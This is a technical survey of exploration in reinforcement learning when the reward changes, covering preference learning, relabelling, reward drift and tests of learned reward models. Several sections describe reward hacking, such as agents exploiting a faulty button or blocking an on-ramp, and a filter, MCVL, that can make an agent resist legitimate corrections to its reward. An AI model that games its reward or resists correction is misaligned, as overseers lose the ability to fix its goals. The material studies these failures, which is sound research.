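Here dᵢ is the number of runs that recover at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still running and not yet recovered just before it. If the first agent's second run had crashed at step 120, the curve would fall to 80% at step 100 and then to 0.8 × (1 − 1/3), or 53%, at step 200. The crashed run would count in nᵢ until step 120. *Too much information* (2022) applies the same estimate to programs that solve logic problems, some of which would have taken too long to finish. The estimate is valid only if the reason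 a run stops is unrelated to how quickly it would have recovered.

### How many runs to use

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few. On one of their tasks, DQN failed badly in about 5% of runs. About 60% of the time, a set of ten runs would include none of these failures, making DQN look better and more consistent than it is. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires 59 runs.

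Dropping the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging makes results steadier but can hide the same failures. Luo averages this way, so his counts of runs that reached each threshold are an important addition.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default method for calculating confidence intervals. The designer draws as many results as there are runs, at random with replacement, and calculates the median or mean of the sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these values forms the interval. It describes the uncertainty in the median or mean rather than the spread between runs, which the survival curve shows better.

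They also advise plotting performance against steps instead of episodes. An agent that wanders for 9,999 steps in its first episode has had far more experience than one that finished in 100. Short episode limits can also hide the fact that an agent is stuck.

### A protocol for a small grid

This test is small enough for a table of values. The grid has 5 × 5 squares. Corner X is worth 1, the opposite corner Y is worth 0.5, and a third corner Z is worth −1. Each of them ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. Episodes start on a random square other than these three and stop after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average returns over all starting squares are:

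| Change | Best possible return | Return of the old best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| X falls to 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Y rises to 2 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Z rises to 2 | 1.46 | 0.74 |

1. Train Q-learning agents for 50,000 steps, apply one of the changes and train for another 50,000. Start all values at 0, break ties at random and use a step size of 0.5, which is safe here because the rewards have no noise.
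2. Test ε at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. For each, find the softmax temperature that gives the same average return before the change with exploration on.
3. Add agents that stop exploring at the change and new agents that start from scratch at that point.
4. Every 500 steps, pause learning and run test episodes from all 22 starting squares, once with the greedy policy and 20 times with exploration on.
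5. Calculate recovery time to 90% of the best return from the greedy tests, and the other three measures from the tests with exploration on.
6. Use at least 30 runs per setting, and more if a few of them fail.
7. For each type of change, plot the survival curves and report the number of recovered runs, the median recovery time and the cumulative loss with bootstrap intervals. Don't average across the types, because a rule that does well when X falls may never discover that Z has improved.

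## Training on a reward model that is updated along the way

When the reward comes from human judgments, it changes many times during training, because developers refit the reward model as new judgments arrive. The developers know when each change happens, but often not how it affected the rewards for actions the agent rarely takes. A refit can also change how the agent explores, even if it adds no information about what people want.

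### The preference-learning loop

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pieces of behavior instead of scoring them. The behavior comes from the sampler, the agent that trains while developers are still fitting the reward model. The process is a loop:

1. The sampler acts, and the system records what it does.
2. The system picks pairs of short segments from the recordings.
3. A person, or a program standing in for one, marks the better segment of each pair or calls them equal.
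4. Developers fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. The sampler trains on the rewards from the new model, and the loop starts again.

The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns rewards into a predicted choice. If S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two segments, then:

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)]

This is a softmax over two segments with a temperature of 1. With totals of 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first segment 73% of the time. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chooses the first segment and 1.31 if they choose the second. Training to reduce this loss raises the rewards in preferred segments and lowers them in rejected ones.

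The formula uses only each segment's total reward, so a comparison doesn't show which step made a segment better. A later refit may therefore move reward from one step to another while predicting the old comparisons equally well. This affects the agent in the same way as any other change in reward.

### From policy gradients to relabelling

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared clips one to two seconds long. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

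They chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted agents that could cope with a changing reward. For the robots, they used a method that limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. They warned that the limit may not ensure enough exploration when the reward changes, so they tuned the method's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, and left its other settings unchanged.

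A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the loop with a value-based agent, an extension of DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent's replay buffer stores no rewards. Whenever the agent samples a transition, the current reward model computes the reward, so outdated rewards can't accumulate. They concluded that reward learning works about equally well with policy gradients and with value-based agents.

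Exploration remained a problem. On two of the nine games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone and needed recordings of expert play. An agent that explores at random visits few kinds of situations, so people have little of interest to compare.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used Soft Actor-Critic, which stores rewards in its replay buffer, and relabelled the entire buffer after every refit of the reward model. Before asking for any comparisons, they trained the agent for 10,000 steps on a reward for reaching states far from those already in the buffer. With 1,400 comparisons on a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling clearly improved performance, and the early exploration improved it further.

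On three locomotion tasks, the full method matched Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. A PPO-based version of the older approach fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. An agent can therefore learn from a changing reward model while using a replay buffer, provided the rewards in the buffer stay current. None of these experiments compared epsilon-greedy with softmax exploration.

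### What relabelling recovers without new exploration

In the two-action example, an agent with ε = 0.1 and a full buffer of one million transitions took about 500,000 steps to switch to B, because the roughly 50,000 stored tries of B still had their old reward of 0.

If a refit causes the change, relabelling immediately gives all 50,000 stored tries of B the new reward of 2, and B needs only seven updates to overtake A. Since B makes up 5% of the buffer, the agent draws seven of these tries in about 140 samples, or fewer than five batches of 32. It doesn't need to take any new actions, so even a purely greedy agent would recover.

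The recovery now depends on how much the agent explored before the refit:

| Exploration before the refit | Tries of B in a buffer of one million | Samples until B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | about 45 | about 154,000 |
| Softmax, T = 0.34 | 50,000 | 140 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 50,000 | 140 |

Even 45 stored tries are useful. An agent that learns from one batch of 32 per step processes 154,000 samples in about 4,800 steps, whereas softmax at T = 0.1 took about 25,600 steps to recover through new tries. But with a buffer of only 10,000 transitions, the same softmax agent would have no stored tries of B in 64% of cases, and would then have to explore because relabelling can't help.

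If the improved reward lies several steps away, the buffer needs a transition for every step of the route. The transitions can come from different trips, because Q-learning passes value back from each state to the previous one. The delivery robot might have recorded a newly valuable street on one trip and the turn leading to it on another. But if it has never recorded the turn, Q-learning can't pass the street's value back to the junction where the robot chooses.

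The comparisons need good coverage, just as the buffer does. In the largest label schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used, people or programs compared 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, which cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million training steps. The reward model has to predict rewards for the rest from those comparisons. If the buffer holds thousands of tries of B, the agent can estimate B's modelled reward precisely, but that modelled reward may be wrong if no comparison included B.

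Prioritized replay can also be slow to reflect a refit of the reward model. The agent in that study updates a transition's priority only when it adds the transition to the buffer or samples it, so a low-priority transition that becomes valuable after a refit can keep its low priority until the agent happens to sample it. A designer could raise the priorities of all transitions whose reward has changed a lot, or sample uniformly for a while after each refit.

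### Changes of scale

The size of a learned reward can drift even when people's preferences stay the same. If the reward model already ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten raises the probability it assigns to each observed choice. For a pair whose total rewards differ by 1, this lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. Further training therefore keeps scaling up the rewards until something stops it, such as a penalty on large network weights or a few inconsistent comparisons.

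Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This is sensible because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, but it also means that inconsistent answers do less to limit the scale of the predicted rewards. If the predicted totals for two clips differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 3 with this assumption and about 10 without it.

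If the rewards grow tenfold, epsilon-greedy behaves as before once the agent has relearned its values, while softmax acts as if the temperature were a tenth as high. For two actions whose values originally differ by 1, with a temperature of 0.34, the probability that softmax chooses the lower-valued action falls from 5% to about 10⁻¹³, so exploration effectively stops. If the rewards instead shrink to a tenth of their original size, that probability rises to 43%.

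While the agent is relearning, a change of scale can affect epsilon-greedy too. Suppose A is worth −1 and B is worth −2, and the refit multiplies every reward by ten. The agent keeps taking A, so A's estimate falls towards −10 while B's is still −2. Even a greedy agent soon switches to B, finds that it is worse and eventually returns to A. With positive rewards, A's estimate rises while B's stays behind, which makes B look even less attractive than it should.

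### Changes of offset

Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine whether all rewards should be higher or lower. Adding 0.1 to every reward in a pair of 25-step clips raises both totals by 2.5, so the predicted choice stays the same. Each refit can therefore shift all the rewards by a different constant.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward raises every correct action value by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 10. The best action and the gaps between action values stay the same. The agent's estimates don't rise equally, however, because it updates only the estimates for the actions it takes.

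Suppose an agent chooses between A and B forever, in a single state and without a replay buffer. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so with γ = 0.99 the correct values are 100 and 99. At T = 0.34, softmax chooses B 5% of the time. If refitting the reward model then adds 0.1 to both rewards, the correct values become 110 and 109. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for A at first rises by about 0.01 per step, while the estimate for B changes only when the agent chooses B.

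As the gap widens, the softmax agent tries B less often, so B's estimate falls further behind. On average, the agent tries B only about twice more before it practically stops. The gap approaches 11, where the agent tries B about once in 100 trillion steps. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 still tries B on 5% of its steps, so B's estimate lags by at most about 1.3 on average before catching up.

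A fall of 0.1 has the opposite effect. The estimate for A declines from 100 towards 90 and drops below B's estimate of 99 after 106 steps. Even a greedy agent then tries B, which is still the worse action, so the refit causes exploration that nobody planned. With more actions, the agent would eventually try every action whose estimate was above 90.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that shifting every reward by a constant is equivalent to changing the value network's initial estimates. A negative shift works like optimistic initial values, and a positive shift like pessimistic ones. In experiments on MountainCar and four small navigation tasks, DQN explored better when 0.5 was subtracted from every reward. When agents learned from a fixed dataset and could not explore, a positive shift helped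 and a negative one hurt.

In these experiments the shift was present from the start of training, when the network's outputs were close to zero. A refit comes later, and raising the network's estimate for A may also raise its estimate for B, because the two estimates share most of their weights. The effect of a mid-training offset could therefore be weaker than in the table-based example but should go in the same direction. Relabelling also weakens the effect if the buffer contains both actions, since the agent then updates both estimates.

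In tasks that can end, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 for a delivery ten steps away, after which the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, going straight there is worth about 0.91, and wandering forever is worth 0. If a refit adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, going straight there is worth about 1.87 and wandering forever is worth 10. The best behavior is now to never deliver the parcel, even though the new model makes the same predictions as the old one for every comparison between segments of equal length.

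### Which changes leave softmax unaffected

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examine which reward functions are interchangeable for a given purpose. Data may leave several reward functions equally plausible, which is harmless if they all lead to the same policy. The reward functions must agree more closely for a softmax policy than for a greedy one, because softmax depends on the sizes of the gaps between action values as well as their ranking.

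Two of the transformations they define leave softmax probabilities unchanged. The first is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, the Φ added on entering a state cancels the Φ subtracted on leaving it. Only the Φ(s) subtracted on leaving the starting state s remains, so the value of every action in s falls by Φ(s) and the gaps between action values stay the same. If Φ is the same in every state, the formula adds a constant to every reward. But Φ must by definition be zero in states where the task has ended, so a constant offset is harmless only in tasks that never end.

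The second is to redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. If turning right is equally likely to lead to either of two streets, rewards of 0 and 1 for the two streets have the same effect as 0.5 for both.

At a fixed temperature, only potential shaping and redistribution of reward among outcomes leave the softmax probabilities the same. If two reward functions give the same probabilities in every state, the gaps between their optimal action values are also the same, so those values can differ only by an amount that depends on the state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value recovers the two reward functions, which therefore differ only by potential shaping, apart from redistribution among outcomes.

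For an agent that has finished relearning, the main cases are:

| Change in the reward | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax at a fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward multiplied by k > 0 | Same behavior | Acts as if the temperature were T/k |
| Constant added, task never ends | Same behavior | Same behavior |
| Constant added, task can end | May prefer another action | May prefer another action |
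| Potential shaping | Same behavior | Same behavior |
| Same ranking of single steps, different spacing | May prefer another action | May prefer another action |

A designer who checks only whether the new model ranks individual steps as the old one did can miss the case in the last row. Without discounting, a route that gives two rewards of 2 is better than one that gives a single reward of 3. If a refit changes the 3 to 9, the rewards keep their order, but the second route becomes better.

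Preference models may well produce something like potential shaping. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots using 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and these agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward. Such shaping can speed up learning considerably even if it doesn't change the final policy.

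### Normalizing the reward model

Normalizing rewards removes much of the accidental drift in their scale and offset. Christiano and colleagues normalized rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Ibarz and colleagues did the same every 100,000 steps, using the clips people had compared and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose this value by experiment and reported that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

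Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a function to keep each reward model's output between −1 and 1. This prevents extreme rewards but doesn't keep their scale constant. Typical rewards could still grow from 0.05 to 0.5 between two refits, which would make a softmax agent explore as if its temperature had fallen to a tenth of its previous value.

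If the designer normalizes rewards using the agent's latest behavior, the reward for a given step falls just because the agent has improved. For example, if the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, subtracting the current average lowers the reward for the same step by 0.8, and with γ = 0.99 the correct values in an endless task fall by 80. Normalizing over a fixed reference set avoids this drift. The set of compared clips is a reasonable substitute because it keeps the old clips, so its average changes more slowly as new ones arrive.

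A constant standard deviation doesn't guarantee constant action gaps either. Suppose half the steps in the reference set score 0 and half score 1. A refit then gives 1% of the steps a score of −20, perhaps because people have started to object to collisions. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 2.1, so the normalized difference between ordinary steps shrinks to about a quarter of what it was. Softmax therefore chooses much more randomly among ordinary actions after the refit.

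Setting a softmax agent's temperature from the gaps between action values is therefore safer. With two actions and a typical gap g, a temperature of 0.34g makes the agent choose the lower-valued action about 5% of the time, whatever the scale of the reward. The designer should measure g after the agent has adapted to the refit and add an exploration floor in case the measurement is off, neither of which epsilon-greedy requires.

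A designer can also correct the old action values at the moment of the refit:

1. Score a fixed sample of transitions with the old and the new reward model, and fit a straight line, new = k × old + b.
2. If k is positive, multiply every action value by k. If the task never ends, also add b/(1 − γ).
3. Relabel the buffer with the new model.
4. Look at the transitions that lie far from the line, because their rewards have changed by more than scale and offset.

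For example, if old scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, the line fits perfectly with k = 2 and b = 0.3. In an endless task, this refit changes nothing that matters, so there is no reason to explore more. In a neural network, the designer can make the correction in the final layer without retraining. If the task can end, it is better to subtract b from the new reward model's scores than to add it to the values.

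Large deviations from the line are a reason to raise ε or the temperature, especially if the reward rose for actions the agent rarely takes. The sample should include some random behavior so that it covers those actions.

### Exploring where reward models disagree

The exploration rules so far ignore how sure the reward model is. Liang and colleagues use this information in a method called RUNE. They train three reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign that people have given too little feedback on that kind of behavior. The agent's reward is:

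total reward = average of the models + β × standard deviation of the models

If the three models assign a step rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. With the starting value β = 0.05, the bonus is about 0.011. An agent that could collect this bonus on every step would gain about 1.1 in value at a discount factor of 0.99, so even a small bonus can change where the agent goes.

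After each refit, RUNE relabels the stored bonuses as well as the rewards. An action the agent has tried a thousand times can still earn a large bonus if nobody has compared it with anything, whereas a count-based bonus would have shrunk by then. RUNE's bonus disappears once people have compared the action and the reward models agree on its reward.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks and to a PPO-based method on one more, with a program supplying the comparisons. These are some of the final success rates, averaged over five runs:

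| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press (PPO) | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

RUNE matched or improved the average in every setting reported, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. On Sweep Into and Door Close, the results without RUNE have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give, so RUNE's advantage there may depend on a single run. More convincingly, RUNE learned faster than three exploration bonuses that ignore the reward models, and on the door tasks its learned reward was closer to the true one.

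The weight β shrinks during training by 0.001% to 0.1% per step, depending on the setting. At 0.01%, it halves about every 6,900 steps and has almost vanished after 100,000. A refit on comparisons that people add that late brings hardly any extra exploration, however strongly the models disagree. A designer who expects late corrections should restart β after each refit or keep it above a minimum.

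Such a bonus may also need adjusting for a value-based agent. Sun and colleagues found that a novelty bonus that is never negative made DQN explore worse, because it acts like a positive offset while everything is still new. Subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive reversed the effect. RUNE's bonus is also never negative, and Liang and colleagues tested it only with Soft Actor-Critic and PPO. A version with a constant subtracted would be worth testing with an epsilon-greedy or softmax agent, at least in tasks that never end.

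Disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since three models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. Using disagreement to choose which clips people compare has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over choosing clips at random. Lee and colleagues saw a benefit on the four-legged robot but not on two simpler ones.

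### Changes the agent should resist

Fast adaptation is harmful if the new reward is an error or a loophole. An agent that finds a faulty sensor that gives a large bonus will quickly learn to exploit it, and better exploration or relabelling speeds this up. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a filter that uses the agent's current values to decide which new experience it should learn from.

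The method, MCVL for short, starts with a set of transitions that contain no exploits. From these the agent learns action values and its own model of the reward. When a new transition arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
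3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its current reward model and action values, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

In one test, the agent earns 1 for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. A button at the bottom gives a reward of 5, but the agent can press it repeatedly only by moving the box down. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent learns to do this. Under MCVL, the copy trained on the button's reward also starts pressing it, but the frozen reward model doesn't include the 5 and counts only the penalty for moving the box down. That copy therefore scores lower, so the agent never learns from the button. In another version, the button doesn't interfere with moving the box up, and MCVL lets the agent learn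 from its reward.

The two copies need many updates before they are compared. After a single update, they still behave almost identically, so their scores are not very informative. Opryshko and colleagues used 500 updates in this task and 5,000 or more in the other grid worlds.

The tests of MCVL covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. The grid-world agents explored with epsilon-greedy. In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while agents without MCVL exploited the faulty reward. On the robots, training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long with MCVL.

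Much of this protection came from starting with a good reward model. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and trained on the initial reward model, kept frozen, the agent matched the one with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter clearly helped in one of the other two, where the frozen model contained errors. In the remaining task, the comparison was unfair because MCVL had access to a simulation that showed the true state of the world and the frozen-model agent did not.

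### When resistance blocks a correction

MCVL evaluates new rewards using old values, so it can reject a legitimate correction for the same reason it rejects an exploit. In the two-action example, suppose the buffer holds only a few old tries of B. Developers refit the reward model because people have made clear that B is better, and B's reward rises from 0 to 2. The agent tries B and observes a reward of 2, while its own reward model predicts 0. The copy trained on this transition switches to B, but the frozen model scores B at 0 and A at 1, so the agent discards the transition and keeps taking A.

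More exploration doesn't help, because the agent rejects each new try in the same way. If the buffer holds many old tries of B, the agent accepts the first few good results, since one of them isn't enough to change the copy's choice. Once one more good result would change that choice, the agent starts rejecting them.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a limit on such mistakes. If the agent's estimates of total reward are never wrong by more than e, the method never rejects a transition that would improve true performance by more than 2e. In the two-action example, the estimate for B is wrong by 2, so the guarantee only covers improvements of more than 4. Switching to B gains 1, so it isn't covered. The guarantee is weakest when the old estimates are badly wrong, which is when a correction matters most.

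They acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. They also suspect that the filter sometimes rejected legitimate transitions on one robot. In a grid world, it became less reliable when they increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, although this changed only what the agent saw. All these tests used faulty rewards from the environment, so it is unknown how the method would handle repeated refits of a preference model.

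The threshold in the first step is also a loophole. In most of the tasks, rewards were scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the method didn't check differences below 0.05. If the agent's reward model caught up after each refit, a correction of 1 could get through in more than 20 small refits, and so could an exploit that grew just as slowly.

A designer who wants the filter to block faulty rewards between refits, but not the refits themselves, has to specify which reward changes are authorized. After an approved refit, the agent should relabel its buffer and initial data with the new reward, retrain its reward model and action values on them, and only then resume filtering.

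The developers still have to decide whether to approve a refit. To help decide, they can test whether the old or the new model better predicts a set of comparisons that neither has trained on. The set should include recent behavior, since a loophole the agent has just found won't appear in older clips. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when they stopped updating it. While feedback continued, people could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared in the clips, and the next refit removed the reward for it. If the agent had resisted that refit, it would have continued to be rewarded for the exploit.

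## Testing whether a learned reward can train a new agent

When developers stop collecting comparisons and keep the reward model they have, good behavior by the sampler is only weak evidence that the model is right. The sampler learned from a series of reward models, and people corrected each one in the states the sampler was visiting at the time. The last model therefore only has to keep the sampler doing what it already does.

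In the relearning test, which is more demanding, developers freeze the reward model, train a new agent (the relearner) on it from scratch, and score that agent on the true reward. Researchers usually run the test on tasks whose true reward they know and have a program make the comparisons.

Not every project needs a learned reward that can train a new agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers who only want a policy for the training environment can keep the sampler (the agent trained alongside the reward model) and discard the reward model. The reward matters if they later want to train an agent with a better algorithm or a different network.

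Ibarz and colleagues had already run a short version of the test in their Atari study. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the model, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward it collected from the model kept rising while its game score collapsed.

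### HalfCheetah: better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues were the first to study such failures systematically. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. They fitted each reward model to 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds, and trained the sampler with Soft Actor-Critic. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each frozen model.

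With more training, the samplers earned more true reward and the relearners earned less. A developer who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the longest training, which produced the worst reward function for training a new agent.

The clips may explain why. With 8 million steps, nearly all of them showed behavior with a high true reward, whereas with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. After five of the 50 rounds, the sampler has trained for about 100,000 steps on the short schedule and about 800,000 on the long one, so the long-schedule sampler has probably stopped making most of its early mistakes with 90% of the comparisons still to come. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to an agent that starts out moving at random.

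They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't isolate it, because with longer training the clips also cover a smaller share of the sampler's steps, at most 2.5% instead of 20%.

### Spurious rewards outside the sampler's usual area

The second task, "stay inside", is a 20 × 20 grid. A wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The sampler used soft Q-learning at a temperature of 0.1. Each reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of which came from random behavior at the start. McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 seeds.

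In this task, McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearner's policy directly, as the best soft policy for the frozen reward at the same temperature. The relearner didn't learn by trial and error, so poor exploration on its part can't explain a failure.

With a single reward model, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons often contained too little information about the outside room. The reward model, a neural network, still predicted a reward for every cell there, and some of those predictions were higher than any reward inside.

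A spurious reward misleads the relearner only if going to collect it has a higher discounted return than staying put. Suppose staying inside earns 1 per step, a faulty cell is 30 steps away, the cells on the way earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying is worth 100. If the faulty cell earns 1.2 per step, going there is worth about 89, so the relearner stays inside. If it earns 1.5 per step, going there is worth about 111, so the relearner moves to the faulty cell and remains there.

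McKinney and colleagues removed the failures by replacing the single reward model with an ensemble of five. They trained each member on a different random resample of the comparisons, normalized each member's outputs separately and used the average as the reward. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so their scores did not show whether a learned reward could train a new agent.

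Averaging works because the models' errors in unfamiliar cells partly cancel. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells, each model's error in each cell is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the inside is worth 2 in the same units. A single model has a 99% chance of scoring at least one outside cell above 2. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to about 0.08%. Real errors are less independent, so averaging helps less in practice.

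The HalfCheetah reward models were single networks, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have helped. If the relearners failed because the reward gave them too little guidance, rather than because of spurious rewards, averaging the outputs of several networks probably wouldn't have helped much.

Longer sampler training did not cause this harm in a third task, where the agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another corner. Both agents improved with more sampler training and then leveled off, with the relearners slightly ahead. But after 400,000 steps, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. A learned reward can therefore get worse on such a measure and still train new agents well.

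McKinney and colleagues think gradual decline is unlikely in small grids. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, in which case a relearner can only match it, or the sampler explores too little and reward learning fails completely. They also caution that their tasks have simple true rewards, that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that remedies found at this scale may not work in larger systems.

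### Exploration by the sampler and by the relearner

The sampler's exploration determines what the reward model learns about. If the sampler stops exploring, nobody checks the reward model's scores for states the sampler no longer visits. Continued exploration lets the comparisons cover more of the environment, but some of them will involve poor behavior that a good agent would never show.

Including a few clips of random behavior can still leave most comparisons between good clips. Suppose one clip in ten shows random behavior and the system pairs clips at random. Then 81% of the comparisons are between two clips of the sampler's best behavior, 18% are between a good clip and a random one, and 1% are between two random clips. The mixed pairs are easy to judge, but they teach the model that random behavior is worse, which is what a new agent needs at the start. If half the clips are random,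 only 25% of the comparisons can teach the model to tell good behavior from slightly better behavior.

McKinney and colleagues didn't compare epsilon-greedy with softmax samplers, so the following is inference. An epsilon-greedy sampler makes random moves wherever it goes, so its clips should include many small mistakes near its usual route. A softmax sampler at a low temperature should supply more comparisons between nearly equal options, but it avoids whatever the current reward model scores badly. If the model scores something too low by mistake, the sampler collects no clips that could correct the score.

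Neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax exploration would cover the far side of the outside room, because a sampler that usually stays inside would need to make many outward moves in a row to get there. As with any distant state, making some episodes fully random is probably better than raising ε or the temperature in every episode.

Other work supports the emphasis on coverage. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset in which only some rewards have labels. Coverage was a dominant factor in how well the final policy performed, even when a weak policy had collected the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards by watching another agent learn. If that agent chooses actions by softmax, the guaranteed accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on how often it visited each state. An agent that merely learns to do well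 may provide too little information about the actions it rejects.

Two recent methods try to cover a wide range of states without wasting comparisons. *SENIOR* (2025) steers the agent towards unfamiliar states that resemble what people have preferred. *UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty to guide exploration only while people are still giving feedback, then switches to the learned policy. This timing makes sense because an unfamiliar state found after the last comparison can no longer improve the reward model. But a sampler that visits only promising states may leave poor ones unchecked.

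A relearner starts without behavior learned from earlier reward models, so it explores states that the sampler learned to avoid or never saw, and receives whatever reward the frozen model gives there. Trying an action corrects an overestimate of its value, but doesn't correct a reward that the frozen model sets too high, so each visit reinforces the error.

A relearner that explores too little can therefore pass the test by luck. Suppose the only spurious reward takes five particular moves off the usual route to reach, and the relearner gets one chance per episode to make them. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent with four possible moves and ε = 0.1 has about a 0.01% chance of finding the reward, while an agent that acts randomly is almost certain to find it.

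### Retraining tests from 2025 and 2026

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written reward that an agent can exploit. In the paper's traffic simulator, for example, the written reward is average speed, so the automated cars block an on-ramp to stop other vehicles from merging. The method compares the exploiting agent's behavior with that of a reference policy and learns a correction to add to the written reward.

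Because of McKinney and colleagues' findings, new PPO agents were also trained on the repaired rewards, with three seeds. They came close to the best possible performance in traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy and glucose monitoring for diabetes. Training for longer than during the repair improved performance in the pandemic task and did not reduce it in traffic control, but performance in glucose monitoring eventually got worse.

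Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is a reasonable precaution when using such a reward, but it is too lenient as a test because an agent may find a loophole only after more steps.

A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one. They attribute this to the random policy's coverage of states and actions. When they replaced half of the comparisons with pairs drawn entirely from the trained agent, learning became less stable and needed more comparisons, although the pandemic results were eventually better.

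A relearner can also succeed where the original agent failed, so the original agent's failure doesn't show that the reward is unusable. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic instead of from comparisons. In one case, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its goal in 4.2% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random moves. New PPO agents trained on the frozen reward reached it in 59%.

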